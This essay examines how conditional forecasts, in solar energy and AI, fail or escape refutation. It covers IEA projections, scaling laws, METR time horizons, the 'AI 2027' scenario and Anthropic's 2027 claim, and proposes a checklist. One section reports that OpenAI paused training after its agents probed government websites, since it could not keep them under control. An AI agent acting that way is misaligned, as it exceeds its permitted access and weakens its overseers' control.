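The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has a much worse record on solar power. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios conditional on government policy. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar installations fall until 2035, when the world adds 90 gigawatts (GW), according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025, the IEA expected the world to add nearly 600 GW that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

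The agency has responded that its scenarios are not forecasts, since they assume certain policies and governments later adopted others. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that this defence excuses any error and that outsiders cannot see how the model works. Without the model, outsiders can't rerun the old projections with the policies governments later adopted. Estimates of how much of the error came from the policy assumptions and how much from the method therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, most of which points to the method.

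First, the IEA underestimated solar installations repeatedly. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how the agency raised the starting point in each edition to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant installations from there. A new subsidy could explain why one edition was too low, but the next edition would have included it. Policy could explain the whole series only if governments kept surprising the agency in the same direction for years.

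Some of the IEA's inputs were also wrong for reasons unrelated to policy. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, found that by 2015 solar had already reached the costs the IEA had assumed for 2025–2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*, 2015). The group argues that only worldwide political opposition to solar could have produced the path the IEA projected (pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*).

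According to pv magazine, researchers who examined every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low. The agency could evidently forecast slow changes in a large system, but it did badly on a small industry growing by around 30% a year.

Policy changes are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the 2018 scenario and actual solar installations, which in 2025 were about six times the annual level the scenario implied. That same year, the IEA cut its forecast for the growth of renewable capacity up to 2030 by only 5%, or 248 GW, and linked slower solar growth to large policy changes in the United States and China, the two biggest markets. The comparison is loose because the IEA's figure covers all renewables over several years.

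Wright's law helps explain how such an error sustains itself. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar capacity and adds 100 GW a year. After seven years it has 1,200 GW, and panels are 28% cheaper. If yearly additions instead grow by 30% a year, the total reaches about 2,800 GW, panels are 48% cheaper, and additions in the seventh year exceed 600 GW. A modeller who assumes constant additions will therefore forecast a smaller fall in cost, which makes constant additions seem reasonable. Policy also depends partly on cost, because governments are more willing to support solar power when panels are cheap.

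The 2025 *Outlook* again projects fairly flat solar installations, averaging 540–650 GW a year to 2035 depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time the agency could be right, because electricity grids may struggle to absorb more.

### Scaling laws and what OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

AI companies use a conditional forecast with almost the same mathematics as Wright's law. A scaling law relates the computing power used to train a language model (its training compute) to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In a common version of the law,

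loss = E + A / C^α

C is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the loss by 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by 29%. The law also assumes that developers keep the same training methods and type of data, so these are part of the condition too.

OpenAI tested such a forecast on GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report on the model describes fitting a curve to smaller models trained with the same methods but at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on the company's own computer code, was very close to the forecast.

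OpenAI also tried to predict a useful ability, the share of short programming exercises that GPT-4 would solve. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This was a success for a forecast made in advance, but it covered only one model, and companies have less reason to publish predictions that fail.

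Loss is easier to predict partly because it averages over a huge number of small predictions. Many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. The table shows an invented task with 20 steps, each equally likely to succeed.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
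| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 97.5% | 0.03 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves from row to row. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no ability at first and then a sudden improvement. In principle she could predict the last column from the first, but for most real tasks nobody knows how many steps are essential or how much harder some are than others.

Average loss can also hide changes that matter for a task, which may depend on just a few tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a model may become better at predicting some tokens and worse at others while its average loss barely moves.

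In November 2026, OpenAI published more of its loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's current main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, while its recent models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave a 37% probability to the correct next token, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.76 would give it 47%. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

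The same figures show that useful abilities can improve a great deal while loss hardly changes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from further training after the initial stage and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. This doesn't refute the scaling law, which forecasts only what happens if companies greatly increase initial training, not what they can achieve by other means. But a forecast of AI's 2025 abilities based on loss would have been far too low.

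The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for that. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that the test data come from OpenAI's internal code and that other developers use different data, so losses cannot be compared directly across developers.

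### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers disagree about how well compute predicts scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds no predictable relationship in most cases. Scores on some tasks jump suddenly, fall as models grow or follow no trend, and changing the training data can change the pattern. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes instead that a simple formula can predict accuracy directly from training compute.

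Conflicting claims about how predictable model performance is can both be right if they assume different conditions. A company that makes a larger version of its own model can keep the data and methods constant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy often followed simple laws under these conditions. An outsider comparing models from several companies can't control these factors, and two models with the same training compute may differ greatly because one company did more training afterwards. Some companies may also have trained on material resembling the test, which can make scores look more predictable than the underlying ability is.

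How far a forecast extrapolates also affects its accuracy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests this by fitting a curve to models trained with little compute and predicting the results of a target model trained with much more. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and the error then levelled off at around 10%. When the fit included only smaller models, the error grew and the curve became unreliable. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, so its success may not be typical.

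The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with roughly 3.6 points for a commonly used curve. It uses a model's scores from earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. It can therefore help a developer decide whether to finish a training run, but an investor can't use it to forecast how a model that nobody has started training will perform in 2029.

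Another approach is to predict scores from other scores. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a curve fitted to one model and benchmark doesn't carry over to others. It uses a method from school testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, so that results on some questions help predict results on the rest. This works best when the questions measure similar skills.

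One benchmark score can be compatible with very different abilities at work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a recent error by an experienced forecaster, who had expected AI systems to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy and cheap to check. The factor turned out to be around 20 and possibly well over 100. On tasks chosen at random from AI companies' work, the systems managed only a half or a third of the length that METR measured.

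### A doubling every seven months

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the best-known trend in AI forecasting, and it doesn't use compute figures. The implied forecast was conditional on the trend continuing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. The table extends the seven-month trend from that point and compares it with METR's later results.

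| Model | Seven-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | 3.6 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 4.9 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), not robust |

Horizons kept growing exponentially, as forecast, but much faster than the forecast implied. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the source of the one-hour and 5.3-hour figures, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, too little to make them fit the seven-month trend. Forecasters who gave more weight to the most recent models did better, although in early 2025 they had only a few models to go on.

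The difference in doubling time matters a great deal for longer tasks. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings. AI would reach that point in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in August 2027 if each takes four.

METR's tests may not be able to show which date is closer. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the latest result in the table also depends on how testers treat cheating. The measurements showed that progress was faster than the old trend, but they became unreliable in spring 2026, before they could establish the new rate.

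"If the trend continues" is also a weaker condition than the one in Wright's law. Solar panel production can be measured without knowing the panels' price, but checking whether the time-horizon trend has continued requires measuring the forecast outcome itself. The forecast doesn't include a cause, such as compute or research spending, that could explain a change in pace.

### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded themselves

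In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The scenario contained dated numbers, so it could be checked against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. A score of 100% means that events were on schedule, and 50% means that they were moving half as fast.

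The overall result was about 65%, calculated by averaging the scores within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The authors rejected these figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less important. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the overall result much lower.

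The individual results were very uneven:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model. It grew at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

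Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, had the lowest score, at 17%. In reply to a critique on Second Thoughts, an author explained that this score mostly reflected a change of mind about how much AI had been helping at the start. Another objection in the critique was that most of the numbers behind the 65% average have little to do with what AI can do in the real world. That is a fair objection to the average, since a company's valuation and a test of programming skill measure quite different things.

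In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with a central figure of about 75%. It had dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. Some of the scenario's qualitative claims had also failed. The scenario predicted that China would have consolidated its AI projects and prioritized acquiring compute by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign that it had.

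The August update also shows how much these forecasts depend on quantities that are hard to measure. In a simple version of the model, the speed-up in coding minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the current speed-up at 2x, the doubling time at five months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20x. His estimates imply

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

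He treated 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current coding speed-up. Anthropic's staff had estimated an average of 4x. Starting from 4x would shorten the wait to about 13 months, while starting from 1.04x would lengthen it to nearly four years. The forecasters were encouraged that extrapolating coding speed-ups, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But they chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

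The outlook changed again within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published an update whose title says the intelligence explosion now looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". The project calculates that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario, as quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. In February, this category had been the furthest behind. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

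### Did the training pauses break the condition?

The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". It had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Its earlier dates therefore can't be judged against a single condition.

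Taken literally, the new condition failed almost immediately. On 18 August, two days after the update, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, models learn from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

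A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a forecast whose plausible dates are years apart. A company that loses two weeks should automate coding roughly two weeks later, and a competitor might get there first anyway. The September pause was potentially more serious because it had no announced end. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but withholding a model from the public need not slow research inside the company.

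Evidence from November suggests the pauses had little effect on the overall pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic points to faster progress, and OpenAI's loss figures improved a lot with GPT-6.2 and again with an unreleased model. Voiding the August forecasts because of these pauses would therefore be unreasonable. The November update's condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is closer to what the authors seem to mean, though it doesn't specify how long a pause must last to count. They could add any weeks lost at the leading company to their forecast dates and void the forecasts only after, say, a three-month halt.

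It is also unclear whether a pause for safety is a choice or a technical limit. OpenAI stopped because it could not keep its agents under control. One of the August update's authors thinks alignment might become the bottleneck for automating coding. If so, time spent making models trustworthy is part of going as fast as technically feasible. Another forecaster might count that time as a deliberate slowdown.

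### From money to compute to economic effect

Forecasts about AI investment usually assume that money buys compute, compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI changes the economy. Forecasts of the first step have been fairly accurate. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive by forecasting spending, the price of compute and improvements in algorithms. According to a later review of her model, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much compute each dollar would buy. The compute predictions in "AI 2027" were also mostly on schedule, although outsiders can only estimate the size of the largest training runs.

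Cotra's error was in the next link, algorithmic efficiency. She assumed it would grow 30% a year, but the review puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Someone using her assumption would therefore have forecast much too little progress, even if they had known the exact spending in advance. Forecasts of loss from compute have a better record, but only while training methods stay the same. Forecasts of particular abilities from loss have almost no record, because nobody published a list of which abilities would appear at which loss.

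Forecasters have only recently begun to test the link between capability and revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that covered both. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, while AI companies' total revenue was about twice the forecast. A forecaster who had known the SWE-bench score in advance might have lowered her revenue forecast and made it less accurate.

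The August update includes a formula linking AI capabilities to revenue. Annualized revenue at the leading AI company has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The update treats tenfold annual growth as unlikely to last, so it assumes that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. According to the update, revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power companies devote to serving customers. The formula is based on only a few years of data, all from a boom, so it has never been tested in a year when investment fell.

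No one has yet been able to test forecasts of how highly capable AI would affect national growth or employment, because the condition they depend on has never been met. Economists who forecast 3.3% growth under rapid progress and those who expect 20% or more can both draw on the history of electricity and computers, but neither technology could carry out research or improve its own design.

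## How a conditional forecast escapes refutation, and how to judge one

A forecaster whose prediction fails can usually explain the failure without giving up the beliefs behind it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called such explanations belief-system defences. He collected them from political experts whose forecasts he had followed since the 1980s, and analysed them in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Four matter most for conditional forecasts: the condition was not really met, an outside shock intervened, the outcome almost happened, or the outcome will still happen, only later. Any of these can be true, so the forecaster needs to word the forecast in a way that lets readers check them later.

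### When each defence is fair

An economist predicts that rapid privatisation will make a country richer. After a slump, she says the government never privatised properly. Her defence is fair if the forecast defined "rapid", for example as selling half of all state-owned firms within two years, and the government sold fewer. Without a definition, she can decide what counts as rapid after seeing the result. Defenders of the Treasury's 2016 forecast of a UK recession had this problem when they cited the delay in triggering Article 50.

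Wars and pandemics can upset a sound forecast, so a forecaster may list events that would void it, as Simon and Ehrlich did with the war clause in their bet on metal prices. If a listed event happens, the forecast has to be void whether or not it came true. If an unlisted shock makes the forecast fail, the failure should count against her, because her probability was supposed to allow for surprises. If she was 95% sure, for example, she left only 5% for everything that could go wrong.

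A near miss is easiest to assess when the outcome is a number. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 50.6% voted against independence. Someone who had forecast a vote of 49% for independence, give or take three points, did well, while someone who had been 95% sure of independence can't claim much credit for the narrow margin. Many near misses have no such number. For example, people still disagree about how close Soviet hardliners came to seizing power in August 1991, when they gave up after three days.

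"It is only late" is fair if the forecaster spread her probability over several dates. Suppose she gave an event a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2030. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens by 2030 is

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

She was not refuted, but she should now say 60% instead of 80%. Someone who says "soon" never has to lower a number.

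Tetlock also recorded experts who admitted an error, such as overestimating an enemy, but called it safer than the opposite error. That may be a good reason to prepare for a danger, but it isn't a reason to give the danger a higher probability.

### What Tetlock's experts did when they were wrong

Some of Tetlock's exercises used conditional forecasts. Before an outcome was known, experts estimated how likely it was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if the leading rival view was correct. They also said how confident they were in their own view. These answers determined how much each expert should change her mind after either result. In its review of Tetlock's book, CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research, calls this benchmark Bayesian updating, meaning that beliefs change by the amount the probabilities require.

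Experts whose predictions came true raised their confidence by roughly as much as they should have, but those whose predictions failed lowered theirs by much less than their own earlier answers required. They also agreed more strongly with the defences than the experts who had been right did. The effect was strongest among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain most things with one big idea.

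This doesn't prove that the excuses were false. Shocks and unmet conditions make forecasts fail, so people whose forecasts failed should have more of both to point to. The near misses, the subject of a 1998 paper by Tetlock, are better evidence of selective use, because both groups were judging the same events. Experts who had predicted that the Communist Party would keep control tended to accept that the 1991 coup nearly succeeded, which would make their forecast nearly right. Those who had predicted the Party's fall tended to dismiss this close call, which would have made their own forecast nearly wrong.

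### What a failed prediction counts against

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from the main claim together with side assumptions. If the prediction fails, the main claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew every planet affecting Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unknown planet near the Sun. There wasn't one, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit. Protecting Newton's theory was reasonable both times, because astronomers could look for the proposed planet.

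We can use probabilities to divide the blame for a failed forecast among its assumptions. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of her main claim, that more capable AI brings its developers more revenue. She is also 90% sure that competition won't force prices down, and she treats the two claims as independent. If both are true, revenue is certain to double. Otherwise it has a 20% chance of doubling. Suppose revenue then fails to double.

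| | Before | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 70% | 19% |
| Side assumption: no price war | 90% | 73% |

The probability of the main claim falls more because she was less sure of it. But if she had given a price war a 50% chance, the failure would have lowered the main claim's probability only to 54%. A forecaster can therefore rescue a theory by deciding afterwards that a side assumption was always doubtful, which is a reason to write down the assumption's probability at the start.

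It helps even more if the side assumption can be checked. If prices held up, her main claim is refuted, because revenue would then have been certain to double if the claim were true. If prices fell, she should go back to 70%, because revenue's failure to double is then no evidence about the main claim. Naming "no price war" in advance, along with a source for prices, lets her tell which case applies.

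No forecaster can list every assumption, including ones as basic as honest accounting. A workable rule is that a false assumption can excuse a failed forecast only if the forecaster named it in advance.

### Results that fit every theory

In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that investors would see signs of a bubble whatever the company reported. *Nvidia CEO says the company is in a no-win situation* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a staff meeting less than a day after Nvidia announced record results. Its shares had risen by as much as 5% that day before closing about 3% down. Huang told employees, "If we delivered a bad quarter, it is evidence there's an AI bubble," and said that a great quarter meant Nvidia was feeding the bubble.

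An investor can't consistently treat both a great quarter and a bad one as evidence of a bubble. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of a bubble, an 80% chance of a great quarter and a 20% chance of a bad one. If a great quarter would raise her estimate of a bubble to 45%, a bad one has to lower it to 20%, because the two new estimates, weighted by the chance of each quarter, must average to the 40% she started with.

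But Huang had an interest in making his critics look unreasonable, and one version of their view is consistent. Nvidia's sales are its customers' spending, so a bad quarter would be a sign that the spending was about to fall. A great quarter is weak evidence of whether the spending is wise, but it raises the amount that customers would lose if it isn't. After a great quarter, a pessimist can therefore keep her probability of a bubble the same and raise her estimate of the damage.

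Optimists can make the same mistake. Roytburg quotes an investment strategist who thought sell-offs like that week's often act as a "release valve" and don't signal a real change of direction. Three months later, Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had risen 73% in a year, and an analyst in ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* took this as hard evidence that big technology companies' investment in AI was paying off. Someone who saw the fall in share prices as healthy and also took the rise in sales as proof could not have counted anything that happened in those months against the boom.

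### How far rising capex should move anyone

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first view divided by its probability under the second, and

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose optimists think that the AI equipment that companies buy in 2026 and 2027 will earn more than it costs, while pessimists think it won't. Optimists give capex a 0.9 chance of rising next year, and pessimists give it 0.8, since bubbles usually grow for a while before they burst. A rise in capex would then multiply the odds that the optimists are right by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

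| Probability that the investment pays off | Before | If capex rises | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pessimist | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Someone undecided | 50% | 53% | 33% |
| An optimist | 80% | 82% | 67% |

Capex would have to rise for 26 years in a row to move an undecided person to odds of 20 to 1, even if each year were an independent test, which it wouldn't be. A year without a rise would be more informative, but neither side expects one.

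To learn more, the two sides need an observation that one expects and the other doesn't. Bob Hutchins, chief executive of Human Voice Media, told ITPro that opinion would turn overnight if several large companies admitted that heavy spending on AI had not made them as productive as predicted. Productivity at these companies seems the right thing to examine, since the money has to come from customers in the end. But companies seldom volunteer such admissions, and people can dismiss them. An MIT report had already found that 95% of generative AI pilots struggled to produce a financial return, but it didn't settle the argument.

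Amazon's annual reports offer something easier to settle. They give the operating income of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, and the value of the property and equipment that AWS uses. The two sides could ask:

*Will AWS earn at least as much operating income per dollar of property and equipment in 2028 as in 2026?*

More capex can't produce a Yes by itself, because it makes the second number larger and income has to keep up. If optimists give a Yes a probability of 0.6 and pessimists give it 0.15, the likelihood ratio is 4. A Yes would then raise an undecided person's confidence that the optimists are right from 50% to 80%, and a No would lower it to 32%.

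Amazon could raise the ratio by assuming its servers last longer, which would spread their cost over more years. The parties should therefore use the 2026 accounting assumptions, as far as Amazon's disclosures allow. A harder problem is that AI developers buy computing from AWS with money from investors, including Amazon. ITPro reports that most of the worry about a bubble concerns deals of this kind. If nobody can separate the income from these deals, pessimists might raise their probability of a Yes to 0.3, which would lower the likelihood ratio to 2.

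### What careful wording cannot fix

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs, however well written it is. If the condition does occur, it usually occurs only once, which is too few times to check a probability. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so a single failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Economists can sometimes compare countries or companies instead, but the leading AI developers use similar chips and methods and depend on many of the same investors, so their results aren't independent tests of a forecast.

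A further difficulty is that people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships found in past data may break down when a government tries to use them, because people adjust to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. For decades people have expected 2% inflation, and whenever it reached 4%, unemployment fell to 4%. An economist forecasts that unemployment will be 3% if inflation is 6%. The government then aims for 6% inflation every year. Workers and firms come to expect it, the bracket falls to zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. The condition was met and the formula was right, but the forecast failed because it treated expected inflation as fixed.

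The same could happen with AI. Past data relate the computing power used to train a model to what the model can do. If a law restricted models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers would have a strong reason to make models below the limit more capable, and forecasts based on the old relationship would underestimate the models just below it. Competition can also make a benchmark less reliable. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to outdo each other on METR's time horizon. The more effort companies put into raising the score, the less safe it is to assume that the score still relates to useful work as it did before.

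A forecast can also affect the investment it describes. The Indian Express adds that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to continue METR's curve. It compares the curve to Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and later became a target for chipmakers. The companies investing in data centres also had customers waiting for computing power, so the curve was probably one of several influences on their spending.

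Suppose the chance that a trend continues depends on the probability p that a respected forecaster publishes, because investors act on it:

chance that the trend continues = 0.30 + 0.50 × p

If a forecaster publishes 60% and investors respond, the chance of the outcome becomes 60%, and her forecast is perfectly accurate. The chance would have been 30% if no forecast had influenced investors. Her accuracy therefore partly reflects her influence on investors, and a rival who privately said 30% was not wrong about the technology.

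A warning can also make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose lenders become more careful when they read a forecast of a crash, so that the chance of a crash is 0.50 − 0.50 × p, where p is the published probability. A forecaster who publishes 50% reduces the chance to 25%. She will seem too pessimistic, although 50% was correct before she published it. Only a forecast of one in three would still be correct after publication. In practice nobody knows these formulas, so a forecaster with a large audience should at least say whether her probability allows for people's reactions to it.

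### A checklist, and Anthropic's claim about 2027

These questions cover most of the ways a conditional forecast can go wrong:

1. Could an outsider settle the condition, before the outcome is known?
2. Does the outcome have a threshold, a date and a source?
3. How likely is the condition?
4. Is the "if" a claim about cause?
5. Which events would void the forecast, and do they void successes too?
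6. What result would people who disagree expect?
7. Can the forecaster influence the condition or the outcome?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months. It said that if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks".

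The word "could" makes the prediction about 2027 nearly impossible to refute, because a failure that year would not show that success had been impossible. The prediction about 2026 was also very easy to meet, since the same article cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours of work, which is already two working days.

The article does say where the trend comes from. A footnote adds that METR's trend looks the same at 80% success as at 50%. The rate of growth may be the same, but the dates are not. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Counting "weeks" as two working weeks, or 80 hours, and doubling every four months gives:

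| Success rate | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | January 2027 |
| 80% | 6.1 | February 2028 |

The claim comes true at the very start of 2027 if AI has to succeed 50% of the time, but does not come true that year if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Most employers would want at least the higher rate for a two-week project.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling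 every four months, an error of that size would move any forecast date by about five months.

Whether "the trend" has held also depends on where it starts. Anthropic gives time horizons of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a possible reason. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so horizons can grow quickly in that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Anyone testing the claim should therefore measure the trend from models whose horizons had already passed 30 minutes.

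An outsider would have to rely on METR for the measurement. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish results some time after a model's release and may skip some models. Its January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer out of 228 (METR, 2026). In November METR added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities is still exponential. The title of METR's own post on the update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also calls these capabilities harder to measure.

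The forecast would test nothing if METR's time horizon were used to judge both its condition and its outcome. It becomes a real prediction if the outcome is how well AI does ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no guide to such work, because a computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents and few have a penalty for mistakes. Naam cites data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI managed far shorter tasks than the chart would suggest. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

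METR's November tests point to the same conclusion for one kind of work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The task was demanding and chosen to require judgement, so the result doesn't show how AI would do on a long but well-defined software project.

Anthropic does better at naming what could go wrong: diminishing returns, a lack of research judgement that more computing power can't supply, shortages of chips or electricity, and a sudden outside shock. But it adds that there may be another barrier it hasn't anticipated, which would excuse any failure. It considers a stall unlikely but gives no probability, so readers can't work out an unconditional forecast. Like other forecasts that assume a trend will continue, this one also gives no cause for the trend.

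The company also has some control over the condition, because it trains the models and expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A test of the claim would need a rule for handling pauses like those of August and September 2026. Evidence from inside the company is hard for others to use. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration was due to AI.

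A version that both sides could accept might read:

*If METR reports by 30 June 2027 that a public model has a 50% time horizon of at least 120 hours, then between July and December 2027 AI systems will complete at least 10 of 20 real software projects that would each take a skilled person two to four weeks.*

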